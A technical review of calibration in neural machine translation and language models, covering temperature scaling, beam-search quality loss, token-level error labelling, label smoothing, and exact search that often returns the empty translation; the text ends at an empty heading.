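The standard fix for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature below 1 sharpens it, so with T = 0.5 the same probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Developers choose the T that gives the correct answers in held-out data as much probability as possible.

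A single temperature never changes the order of words at one step, but it can change which sentence scores highest. In Kumar and Sarawagi's two-word example, raising the probability of "That's" from 0.6 to its true rate of 0.7 changes the output from "It's ok" to "That's awesome". If each step had only two possible words, a temperature of about 0.48 would raise "That's" to 0.7. But the second-word probabilities were already right, and the same temperature would push "ok" from 0.91 to 0.99, so the output would improve while the second step became worse calibrated.

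Kumar and Sarawagi therefore let the correction vary. Their method first multiplies the end marker's probability by σ(w₁(c − w₂)). Here c is coverage, the share of source tokens that have received a total attention of more than 0.35 so far, w₁ and w₂ are learned numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With invented values of 20 for w₁ and 0.8 for w₂, the factor is 0.0025 when half the source is covered, which makes ending there very unlikely, and 0.98 when all of it is covered, which barely changes the probability.

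The method then computes a separate temperature for each token at each step:

1/T = g(spread of attention) × h(log-probability of the token)

g and h are neural networks with three units in each hidden layer. Kumar and Sarawagi fitted them on 2,000 sentences, half from the training data and half from the development set, and left the translation model unchanged.

For the recurrent systems, a single temperature and a variable temperature reduced weighted ECE about equally. For the Transformer, the variable temperature cut it from 2.9 to 1.7, but the single temperature raised it to 5.4. Kumar and Sarawagi don't explain the rise. Perhaps the single temperature suited the training sentences in the fitting data, on which a model tends to be right more often than on new text.

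The choice of method had a small effect on the translations. At a beam size of 10, without length normalisation, the variable temperature changed test BLEU by between −0.1 and +0.4, with improvements in four of the six systems. A single temperature lowered BLEU by 0.1 or 0.2 in four of the five recurrent systems, even though it improved their calibration. In the eight-layer English-German system, a single temperature gave the lowest calibration error of all, 2.1, but also the lowest BLEU. Better token calibration therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice among candidate translations.

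Researchers have since tried both kinds of correction on large language models. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), these models are usually fairly well calibrated on next tokens after their initial training, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both worsen their calibration. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a temperature for every token and report 10–50% better calibration than earlier methods on three language benchmarks. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues for a single temperature for calibrating confidence in an answer's meaning, because it applies one constraint to the whole output and preserves the ranking of tokens.

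Varying temperatures may also be hard to learn. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) studies a way to speed up language models in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. Ideal token-by-token temperatures would have made the two models match considerably better, but learned predictors generally failed to find them. None of these three experiments involved translation, so they don't settle which method to use for it.

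### Wide beams after recalibration

Kumar and Sarawagi's account of the beam problem resembles the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A wider beam keeps more partial translations, which makes it more likely that one has a badly inflated score. If each of the other candidates has a 2% chance of an error large enough to put it ahead of the best one, then with a beam size of 4, at least one of the three others gets ahead 6% of the time. With a beam size of 80, this happens 80% of the time. In practice, candidates lower in the beam need larger errors to get ahead, so the true rise would be slower.

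If this is right, recalibration should reduce the BLEU lost when the beam widens. The table compares calibration error on the test data with this BLEU loss on the development set. The beam widened from 10 to 80 for the recurrent systems and from 4 to 12 for the Transformer.

| System | ECE before | ECE after variable temperature | BLEU loss before | BLEU loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Vietnamese, recurrent | 9.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
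| English-German, Google design, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| English-German, Google design, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| German-English, Google design | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| German-English, other recurrent | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| English-German, Transformer | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Recalibration reduced the BLEU loss in five of the six systems, most in the Transformer. This is decent evidence that faulty probabilities contribute to the problem. But the development set also supplied half the sentences used to fit the correction, which probably makes the results look better than they should. The eight-layer system lost slightly more BLEU after recalibration, even though its calibration error had more than halved.

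The Transformer's test results also fit poorly with the theory that calibration error drives the loss from wider beams. When the beam size rose from 4 to 10, the original model lost 0.4 BLEU, the model with variable temperatures lost 0.2, and the model with one temperature lost only 0.1, although its calibration was by far the worst of the three. Differences of 0.1 are too small to prove much.

The correction includes a term that holds back the end marker until the model has covered the source, much as older coverage penalties did. Kumar and Sarawagi didn't test this term separately from the temperatures, so it might account for most of the gains. They regard length normalisation as a hack that treats only the symptom, and it lowered test BLEU in five of their six systems.

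The end-of-sentence marker can't be the whole cause either. Kulikov and colleagues found that training models not to end translations too early reduced the drop in translation quality at wide beams but did not eliminate it, and brought no similar gain at narrow beams.

Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, provide a clearer case in which different settings gave the best calibration and the best BLEU. They subtracted a small constant from every next-token probability of a Transformer, set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest, which removes most of the improbable tokens. At a beam size of 200, this raised English-German BLEU from 37.2 to as much as 39.3, close to the 40.0 that the uncorrected model reached with a beam size of 4. At the setting with the highest BLEU, the model was overconfident on the set-level test, since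 its 200 outputs had 17.9% of the probability but included the human translation only 13.3% of the time. With a constant ten times smaller, the two figures were much closer, at 12.1% and 13.4%, but BLEU was slightly lower, at 39.0.

Miscalibration is therefore best seen as one of several reasons that wide beams produce worse translations. Others are training examples in which the source sentence is copied as its own translation, and the use of a product of probabilities as the score, which favors short outputs because each added token can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

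### Predicted BLEU against actual BLEU

Users can learn little about a whole translation from token calibration. Kumar and Sarawagi test calibration at the sentence level by comparing a translation's predicted BLEU score with its actual one. To get the prediction, they translate a sentence with beam search, draw 100 random samples from the model for the same source sentence, and average the translation's BLEU against these samples. If the samples were distributed like human translations, the prediction would on average equal the BLEU against a real one. They then sort sentences into bins by predicted BLEU and average the gaps between predicted and actual BLEU, which gives an error much like ECE.

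For the recurrent systems, this error ranged from 2.5 to 7.3 BLEU points, and the variable temperature reduced it in every case. The English-Vietnamese system improved most, from 7.3 to 0.9. A prediction in BLEU points is easier to interpret than a log-probability of −12, although it requires 100 extra samples per sentence. As with ordinary calibration, predictions with a low error can still rank sentences poorly.

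The Transformer's error was 98.8 both before and after recalibration. Kumar and Sarawagi explain that its distribution was so sharply peaked that the 100 samples were nearly identical. Each translation would then closely match the samples, so its predicted BLEU would be near 100.

This explanation can't produce the reported number, because the Transformer's test BLEU was about 28 and predicting 100 for every sentence would give an error of roughly 72. Near-identical samples are also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the same model was slightly underconfident. Label smoothing trains the model to give each correct token a probability of about 0.9, and at that level even 25 obvious tokens in a row have a joint probability of only 0.07. In Liang and colleagues' label-smoothed English-German Transformer, the 200 best outputs together had 3.1% of the probability, so random samples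 from it must have varied a great deal.

A fault in the sampling or the calculation seems more likely, especially as the figure was the same at two beam sizes. The test therefore has no usable result for the Transformer, and the figure should not count as evidence that Transformers are very poor at predicting the quality of their own translations.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ott and colleagues describe their models as well calibrated on tokens and on sets of sentences, while Kumar and Sarawagi found miscalibration in all six of theirs. The choice of measure can explain some of this disagreement. Overestimates and underestimates for single outputs can cancel out in the set-level test, whereas weighted ECE compares probability with accuracy separately in each bin.

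But the models also differ. Kumar and Sarawagi downloaded an English-French convolutional system from the same software library that Ott and colleagues used, and found it well calibrated in initial measurements. They left open why.

Architecture is probably not the main reason the results differ. Liang and colleagues ran the set-level test on English-French Transformers. Without label smoothing, the 200 outputs had a total probability of 9.8% and included the human translation 9.4% of the time, nearly as good a match as the convolutional model's. With smoothing, the figures were 2.5% and 9.5%. Smoothing made the Transformer underconfident, and Kumar and Sarawagi also found underconfidence in theirs.

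The amount of training data plausibly explains the overconfidence of the recurrent systems, because a model that has partly memorised its training data tends to be overconfident on new text. The English-French convolutional model had almost the same perplexity on its training data as on held-out sentences, 2.54 against 2.56, so it had hardly overfitted. The English-German model, trained on about an eighth as much data, had a wider gap, 5.14 against 6.36.

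In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) trained Transformers on only 200,000 to 610,000 sentence pairs. Without smoothing, their ordinary ECE was between 0.146 and 0.188, roughly three times that of Müller and colleagues' unsmoothed Transformer. The comparison is rough because the languages and training set-ups differ. Within Peters and Martins's own experiments, the largest data set did not give the lowest error. None of these studies varied the amount of data while holding everything else fixed, so attributing the higher error to smaller data sets remains a guess.

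## Calibration when the model continues its own output

Kumar and Sarawagi measured token calibration under teacher forcing. In real use, a model that makes a mistake must continue from text unlike its training data. This mismatch between training and use, called exposure bias, could make a model much less reliable in practice than its calibration under teacher forcing suggests.

In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) measured how calibration differs when a model continues its own output. They trained Transformers with label smoothing on 1.9 million English-Japanese, 4.5 million English-German and 20.6 million Chinese-English sentence pairs, then translated with beam search and tested the calibration of the output tokens. Their token-level results don't show whether a beam score ranks whole translations by quality.

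### Labelling each token right or wrong

In free generation, the output and the human translation soon differ in length and word order, so comparing them requires deciding which tokens correspond. Wang and colleagues matched tokens using the edits counted by translation error rate (TER). Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, allow edits that insert, delete or substitute one word, or move a block of words. Finding the smallest number of edits takes too long, so the program looks for useful moves one at a time and then computes the remaining edits exactly.

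The edits give every output token a label. A token that matches the reference counts as correct, even if it had to be moved. A token that the edits replace counts as a mistranslation, and one that they delete counts as an over-translation. Reference words missing from the output indicate under-translation, and a simple rule assigns these errors to output tokens.

In an example from Snover and colleagues, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the output is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". One edit moves "this week", two turn "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia", and one adds "American". Four edits over 13 reference words give a TER of 31%. Ten of the 12 output words count as correct, and the two in "the Saudis" count as wrong.

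### Why the gap grew from 1.39 to 15.83

On English-German validation sentences, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 percentage points under teacher forcing and 15.83 in free generation. The gap also grew sharply for the other two language pairs. The models were mainly overconfident, but they were underconfident on tokens they gave low probabilities. This underconfidence was worse for English-Japanese than for Chinese-English, which Wang and colleagues attribute to English-Japanese having less training data.

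They blame the larger gap on exposure bias. However, this test would show a large gap even for a perfect model. Suppose a sentence has two equally common translations, each five words long, that share no words. A perfect model gives each opening word a probability of 0.5 and every later word a probability of 1. Under teacher forcing, its ECE is zero because the opening word is right half the time and the later words are always right.

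In free generation, the model returns one of the two translations. Half the time the reference is the other one, and all five words count as wrong. The first word is still well calibrated, but the other four have a probability of 1 and an accuracy of 0.5. The ECE is 4/5 × 0.5 = 0.40, even though every translation the model returns is correct. So the figure of 15.83 mixes real errors with valid differences in wording, and the experiment can't separate them.

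### Which tokens the models over- and underestimate

To see where miscalibration occurs, Wang and colleagues held out 100,000 training sentences, retrained the models on the rest and sorted the output tokens into bins by probability. If the gap between average probability and accuracy in a bin exceeded a threshold, they counted every token in that bin as over- or underestimated. They then looked for kinds of token that were unusually common in either group. In Chinese-English, for example, the 3,000 most frequent tokens made up 87.6% of the output but only 77.3% of the overestimated tokens.

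| Property | More common among overestimated tokens | More common among underestimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Tokens outside the 3,000 most frequent | The same, but less so with more training data |
| Position | No clear pattern | First third of the sentence |
| Word fragments | Yes | Yes |
| Part of speech | Verbs | Adjectives, in English-German and Chinese-English |
| Match with the source | Tokens that share one source token with other output tokens | Tokens that translate two or more source tokens |

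Because the label belongs to the whole bin, the finding about verbs means that verbs tend to have probabilities in a range where the model as a whole is overconfident. It doesn't show that verbs are right less often than their own probabilities imply. Testing that would require comparing confidence and accuracy for verbs alone.

Miscalibration also varied with the kind of translation error. The researchers measured the overlap between error labels and miscalibration labels with cosine similarity, which here is 0 if two labels never occur on the same token and 1 if they always occur together. Over all three language pairs, mistranslation overlapped more with overestimation (0.39) than with underestimation (0.21), as did over-translation (0.34 and 0.26). Under-translation overlapped more with underestimation (0.32) than with overestimation (0.26).

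This could help a translator, since it suggests that a confident model is more likely to have chosen a wrong word than to have left something out. But the differences are modest, and part of the link comes from the method, because the same TER labels determine both the errors and the accuracy of each bin.

### Label smoothing and dropout

Wang and colleagues next varied how they trained the English-German model. Besides label smoothing, they tested dropout, which disables random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. They also proposed a new method, graduated label smoothing.

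Graduated smoothing trains two models. The first uses ordinary smoothing and estimates a confidence for each token in the training data. The second is trained with a smoothing strength of 0.3 on tokens with confidence above 0.7, no smoothing on tokens below 0.3, and the usual 0.1 on the rest. The target probability for the most confident tokens is then about 0.7 instead of 0.9, which directly discourages very high probabilities.

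| Training | ECE, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 10 | ECE, beam 100 | BLEU, beam 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 25.49 | 23.03 | 26.46 | 22.90 |
| Label smoothing only | 14.99 | 24.51 | 15.97 | 24.58 |
| Dropout only | 20.75 | 27.52 | 22.57 | 26.93 |
| Both | 14.26 | 27.65 | 14.75 | 27.68 |
| Graduated smoothing and dropout | 5.07 | 27.76 | 5.23 | 28.07 |

Label smoothing affected calibration more than dropout did, but dropout had more effect on translation quality. For a model that already used dropout, ordinary smoothing cut ECE by 6.5 points but raised BLEU by only 0.13 at a beam size of 10. Graduated smoothing then removed almost two thirds of the remaining calibration error and added 0.11 BLEU.

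Better calibration seems to help more with wide beams. When the beam grew from 10 to 100, both models without smoothing lost BLEU, while the three with some form of smoothing gained slightly. This fits, but only loosely, Kumar and Sarawagi's view that miscalibration contributes to the loss of quality with wide beams. The model with neither smoothing nor dropout had the highest ECE but lost only 0.13 BLEU, while the model with dropout alone lost 0.59.

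Graduated smoothing worked best for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8. It reduced the share of overestimated tokens from 39.7% to 29.1% but raised the share of underestimated tokens from 14.1% to 31.6%.

### Larger decoders

Enlarging the whole network improved the translations but made calibration worse. Wang and colleagues deepened the encoder and decoder from 6 to 24 layers, which raised BLEU from 27.65 to 28.86 and ECE from 14.26 to 14.99. When they deepened only the encoder, BLEU rose further, to 29.09, and ECE stayed at 14.28. Doubling the layer width gave a similar result, with an ECE of 16.09 when they widened both the encoder and decoder and 14.83 when they widened only the encoder.

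Their explanation is that the decoder produces the probabilities more directly. The models with larger decoders also lost about 0.2 BLEU at a beam size of 100, while those with only a larger encoder improved. But the differences in ECE are small compared with the effect of label smoothing, so training matters more here than size.

### How many of the errors are real?

When Snover and colleagues introduced TER, they already knew that it penalises good paraphrases. They asked annotators to create a new reference for each output by editing the output only as much as fluency and meaning required. With these references, the edit rate fell from 49.6 to 33.5, even though the original score had used the closest of four references. Substitutions fell most, from 25.8 to 14.6, presumably because many of them had only replaced one synonym with another.

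Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, asked expert translators to re-label Transformer translations that already had TER word labels. The translators marked words that distorted the meaning or broke the target language's grammar. The share of words marked wrong fell from 28.15% to 9.62% for English-German and from 54.33% to 16.62% for English-Chinese. The TER labels had come from comparing each output with a corrected version of itself. Using an independent reference, as Wang's team did, would probably lead to even more correct words being marked as errors.

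In English-German, TER therefore wrongly marked about 18 words in every hundred as errors, which is more than the calibration gap of 15.83 points. The two studies used different systems and texts, so one can't subtract one figure from the other. Still, false errors could account for much of the apparent overconfidence. They also make the success of graduated smoothing harder to interpret. If many of the confident "errors" were good paraphrases, the method lowered ECE partly by making the model less confident in good words.

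Human labels can even reverse the direction of the calibration error. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, compared token probabilities with errors that human annotators had marked in translations from English into five languages. ECE was 0.15 for Aya23 and 0.10 for Llama3-70B, two open language models from 2024. Plots of confidence against accuracy showed that Llama was underconfident, meaning its tokens were right more often than their probabilities implied. These models differ from the 2020 Transformers in many ways, so the change of labels may not be the only cause.

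Human editors disagree about which words in a translation are wrong. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used translations by a version of NLLB-200 that six professional editors had each corrected separately. They measured how well various signals predicted which words a given editor would change, using average precision, for which random guessing scored 0.17 and a perfect signal would score 1. Low token probability scored 0.23, while using the other editors' changes as the predictor scored only 0.28 on average. Probability was thus a weak detector of errors, but much of the distance to a perfect score reflects disagreement among the editors.

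### Wrong words with high probability

Paraphrases can't explain all of the confident errors. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, hand-labeled the words of 200 Chinese-English translations, marking a word as wrong only if it was definitely a mistake. The model gave a high probability to 35.8% of the wrong words and a low probability to 24.9% of the right ones. In one translation, it gave high probabilities to the words "a figure who loves to play", a mistranslation of a Chinese phrase about an actress who played a role.

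A user who checks only low-probability words would therefore miss over a third of the mistakes and waste time on a quarter of the good words. This is a failure of ranking, which can happen even when a model is well calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 900 words a probability of 0.95 and 100 words a probability of 0.5. It will make 45 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second, so 47% of its mistakes will be high-probability words.

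The other figure is a better sign of miscalibration. If "low" means below 0.5, at least half of the low-probability words should be wrong if the model is calibrated. Given the two percentages that Lu and colleagues report, that is at least 28% of all words. Expert annotators in the 2023 comparison found far fewer mistakes, so underconfidence is the more likely explanation, although the calculation depends on the cutoff between high and low.

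### A confidence score learned from hints

Instead of correcting the probabilities, Lu and colleagues trained a second output that estimates confidence directly. During training the model can ask for a hint, which mixes the correct answer into its prediction, but each hint carries a penalty. At each step a small network produces a number c between 0 and 1. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the adjusted probability is c × p + (1 − c), and the loss for that token is

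−log(c × p + 1 − c) − λ log c

When c = 1, the model gets no hint and no penalty. As c approaches 0, the model receives the full answer, but the penalty becomes very large. The weight λ controls the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and p is 0.2. Without a hint the loss is 1.61, and the best value of c, 0.625, lowers it to 1.16. If p is 0.9, the same hint raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.53. In general, a hint can lower the loss only if p is below 1/(1 + λ). Training therefore pushes c down at points where the model tends to give the correct token a low probability.

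The model could use hints instead of learning difficult words. To prevent this, λ starts at 30, where a hint lowers the loss only if p is below about 0.03, and falls to around 1 over 150,000 training steps for the larger data sets. Hints are also available for only half of each training batch. The small network takes its input from the lower layers of the decoder, because using the top layer for both tasks made the translations worse. During translation, there are no correct answers to use as hints, and c serves as the model's confidence in each word.

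Two graduate students labelled the words in 250 further Chinese-English translations. The learned score separated right words from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.726 for token probability. Monte Carlo dropout did about equally well, at 0.865, but it requires running the model many times. In all four language pairs tested, the learned score averaged over a sentence also followed human ratings more closely than the mean log-probability. Adding the learned score left BLEU almost unchanged.

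The score also helped identify unfamiliar material in some cases. When the system was trained on news, the score distinguished news from texts about COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.641 for probability. Probability did slightly better at distinguishing news from translations of the Quran, which are much easier to tell apart.

These tests measure only ranking, so they don't support Lu and colleagues' claim that their score is well calibrated. The score depends on the decoder's state before it chooses a word, so it is the same for every candidate word at that point. It can flag a risky position in a sentence but can't show which of two words would be better there.

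They also used the score to vary label smoothing, giving less to tokens with above-average confidence and more to the others, which is the opposite of graduated smoothing. This raised BLEU by 0.35 to 0.79 over ordinary smoothing in four language pairs. Since opposite rules both improved BLEU a little, such gains are poor evidence that either rule made the probabilities more accurate.

### Longer texts and larger models

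Mistakes have little time to accumulate in a sentence of 25 tokens, but a language model may write hundreds or thousands. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied how this affects its probabilities. They used a definition of calibration that doesn't require anyone to label tokens as right or wrong. A model is entropy calibrated if

average of −log P over its own texts = average of −log P over human texts

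The left side is the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty as it generates text. The right side is its log loss, which measures how improbable human-written text is under the model. If the entropy is higher than the log loss, the model is underconfident and its text tends to become incoherent. If it is lower, the model is overconfident and tends to repeat itself. Because both sides are averages over many texts, the test can't show whether the score of a particular sentence is reliable.

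Cao and colleagues tested models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed steady or fell slightly as the text went on, but entropy on the models' own text kept rising. The models became less confident as they wrote, whereas Wang's team had found mainly overconfidence. One likely reason is that these models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they sometimes picked very unlikely ones, which beam search avoids.

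Larger models were barely better calibrated on ordinary prose. For the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, calibration error on the Wikipedia passages and stories scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger would have only about 26% less error. For code, the exponent was around −0.35, so the same increase in size would reduce error by about 55%. The two older families showed almost no improvement on prose.

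The researchers explain this with a simplified model that starts to go wrong whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. More data repeats some of these tokens but also introduces new ones. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. In the prose, α was close to 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data hardly helps. In the code, α was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. With only three data sets, this agreement is suggestive at best.

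In this account, the risk of going off course depends heavily on the length of the text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the model off course, about 2% of texts will have gone off course after 25 tokens and 63% after 1,000. A translation model that works sentence by sentence would therefore be much less exposed to the problem than one that writes a whole document, and the source text may also help keep it on course, though Cao and colleagues did not test translation.

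Users rarely see the rising entropy because developers suppress it. Lowering the temperature reduced entropy, which made the models' prose more stable but less varied, and increased log loss on human text. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, usually had the same effect and left some of the largest models with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues proved that a model can in principle be calibrated without increasing log loss, by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. The procedure isn't practical because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every step.

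*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested directly how a model's own mistakes affect its later answers, using a task in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total. It found that mistakes led to more mistakes, and that Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw only its most recent turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises that work, larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering removed it. Each step of the task had one right answer, so paraphrase can't explain the extra errors, though it might in translation.

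## Exact search and the empty translation

Wider beams find outputs that are more probable but often worse, yet even a very wide beam leaves almost all possible translations unexamined. For *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search program that always finds the most probable output and ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-German Transformer. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable German translation was the empty string, which the model produces by ending the sentence before generating any words.

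This is a test of how probability ranks rival translations of one sentence, and it looks only at the very top of the ranking.

### How the search avoids checking everything

Each further token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so extending a translation never raises its probability. Suppose the search has already found a complete translation with a log-probability of −9. It can then discard any partial translation at −9.5, because no continuation of it can reach −9.

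Stahlberg and Byrne use the score of the beam search output as the initial best score. Their program extends one partial translation at a time, drops it when its score falls below the best score, and updates the best score whenever it finds a better complete translation. At every step it tries the end-of-sentence marker first, which often produces a high score early and so rules out more of the remaining candidates.

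| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of the sentences.

Most of these misses avoided an empty translation. With a beam size of 10, beam search never returned an empty string, so it missed the most probable output for all 51.8% of sentences where that output was empty. It missed a non-empty most probable output for only 5.9% of sentences, or about one in eight of those that had one. Beam search is therefore quite good at finding the most probable output when that output is not empty.

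Other networks had the same problem. The most probable output was empty for 47.7% of the sentences with a recurrent model, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger Transformer. Long sentences were the worst affected. With the first Transformer, the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

### Why short outputs win

The empty string can be more probable than a good translation for the same reason a broken-off sentence can, even if the end marker has a probability of only 0.001 at the first step. Suppose a good translation has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The product of these probabilities is about 0.00013, so the empty string is more than seven times as probable. At 0.8 per token, the empty string is more probable than any translation of 31 tokens or more.

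Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same thing in a Chinese-English model, whose most probable output was empty for 57.7% of the sentences. The model correctly gave the empty string a lower probability for longer source sentences. But that probability fell only moderately, while the probability of any particular full translation shrinks roughly exponentially with length.

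The empty string is the extreme case of a bias toward short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search often returned translations between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length.

### What length normalisation repairs

Dividing the score by the number of tokens removes the empty string's advantage. In the example above, the empty string has a mean log-probability of −6.9, since the end marker is its only token, while the full translation has a mean of −0.22.

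Exact search is harder with this rule, because adding a very probable token can raise the mean. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore searched for the best output of each length separately and compared the winners. They stopped the search for any sentence that took more than a day, so their results cover only 48.3% of the test set. These were presumably the easier sentences, since BLEU is higher on them.

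| Search | BLEU, summed log-probability | BLEU, mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam size 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam size 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

With the mean score, complete search no longer harms translation quality, but it doesn't improve it either, and it remains 0.6 BLEU below ordinary beam search with the summed score. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects the length but not the model. The 0.6-point gap alone is weak evidence for that, but as Yoshida and colleagues point out, normalisation clearly can't fix copying, because a copy is about as long as a translation.

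Much of the trouble with exact search comes from length alone, as experiments that fix the length in advance show. When Stahlberg and Byrne constrained exact search to the length of the beam-search output, both methods scored 37.0. When they constrained it to the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9. Yoshida and colleagues did something similar for lengths of up to 12 tokens and found that the most probable outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a whole sentence. A beam score is therefore much safer for comparing two translations of the same length than for comparing a long one with a short one.

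Missing a more probable output can also make a translation worse. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translator for a variety of Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, that sometimes stopped mid-word on very short inputs. Raising the beam size from 4 to 8 fixed this in the developers' tests, because the complete word stayed in the beam long enough for its score to overtake the fragment's.

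### The ten most probable outputs

Two models could both rank the empty string first, while one ranks excellent translations just below it and the other ranks nonsense there. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) therefore extended exact search to the ten most probable outputs. Their program keeps the ten best complete outputs found so far and discards any partial translation that scores below the tenth. On 100 sentences, this took 15,916 seconds, compared with 453 for beam search.

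To judge the order of the ten, they rated each output with COMET, the neural metric trained on human judgements. The best output gets 9 points, the next 8, and so on down to 0. Their measure, kRG, gives more weight to the outputs that the model ranks higher:

kRG = 100 × [Σ points at position j / log₂(j + 1)] ÷ [the same sum for the perfect order]

The paper describes a score of 0 as a completely wrong order, but the formula can't produce 0 with ten outputs. A fully reversed order scores about 61 and a random order averages about 80.4, so any result has to be compared with 80.4.

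Yan and colleagues trained Transformers with label smoothing on 1.25 million Chinese-English, 4.5 million English-German and 35.7 million English-French sentence pairs. The standard model's ordering scored 81.4 for Chinese-English and 80.2 for English-German, about the same as a random order. A recurrent English-German model scored 83.6, a sixth of the way from random to perfect. A Transformer trained on 37 million newer, filtered English-German pairs also scored 80.2, so older, noisier data does not explain the low score.

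In one of their examples, the source is a question about two sets of lights placed close together. The empty string ranked first, with a log-probability of −9.04. The output with the highest BLEU ranked tenth, at −11.39, which makes it about a tenth as probable. Two of the other outputs stopped halfway through the question, and the rest were near-duplicates. The second and third differed only in whether they used *nah* or *nahe*, two forms of the German word for "near", yet their BLEU scores were 20.5 and 7.5. COMET should be less sensitive to such details, but no score can sensibly rank equally good translations, so a random order among near-duplicates is less worrying than it sounds.

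The empty strings also lower kRG. If the worst output comes first and the other nine are in random order, kRG averages about 70. An empty string came first for 64.7% of the English-German sentences, yet the overall average was 80.2. Assuming that COMET rated the empty strings worst, this suggests that the outputs below them were ranked better than randomly. Empty strings don't fully explain the low scores, though, because one version of the model had almost none and still scored only about 82.

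### Depth, width and artificial data

A second measure, kQRG, replaces the points with COMET ratings, so it depends on both the quality and the order of the ten outputs. A score of 0 corresponds to average translations and 100 to strong ones in perfect order. Three professional translators rated the five most probable outputs of nine Chinese-English systems, and their ratings correlated with kQRG at 0.86. This correlation supports kQRG as a measure of overall quality but doesn't validate kRG.

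The table shows how the English-German results changed with the model and its training. The baseline has a 6-layer encoder and a width of 512.

| Model | BLEU with beam search | Most probable output empty | kQRG, ten most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.2 | 64.7% | −60 |
| 18-layer encoder | 28.0 | 53.6% | −44 |
| Width 1,024 | 28.5 | 44.7% | −35 |
| No label smoothing | 26.8 | 34.9% | −18 |
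| With back-translation | 27.4 | 27.3% | −13 |
| With forward translation | 28.1 | 0.9% | 43 |

Back-translation adds training pairs in which a model has generated the source sentence from a human target sentence. In forward translation, a model generates the target sentence instead. Machine translations presumably vary less than human ones, so a model trained on them can concentrate its probability on fewer wordings. Each full translation is then more likely to have a higher probability than the empty string.

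Most of these differences don't show up in beam-search output. Removing label smoothing almost halved the share of empty strings, yet BLEU fell slightly. Increasing the model's width helped more consistently than increasing its depth. In Chinese-English, a deeper encoder had no clear effect, while a deeper decoder improved the ten most probable outputs but made random samples worse. Increasing the width from 384 to 1,024 improved the quality of the top ten outputs (kQRG rose from −86 to −54) but not their ranking (kRG fell from 82.1 to 80.6).

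For the standard Chinese-English model, the ten outputs of beam search were far better than the ten from exact search, with a kQRG of 19 compared with −75. But the kRG of the beam outputs was 80.8, again close to random, so picking the most probable one was not much better than picking blindly.

Probability did rank outputs clearly better than chance when Yan and colleagues tested 200 random samples per sentence. These samples differ much more in quality, so probability seems able to separate good translations from bad ones, but not the best translation from others that are nearly as good.

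### Is the model wrong?

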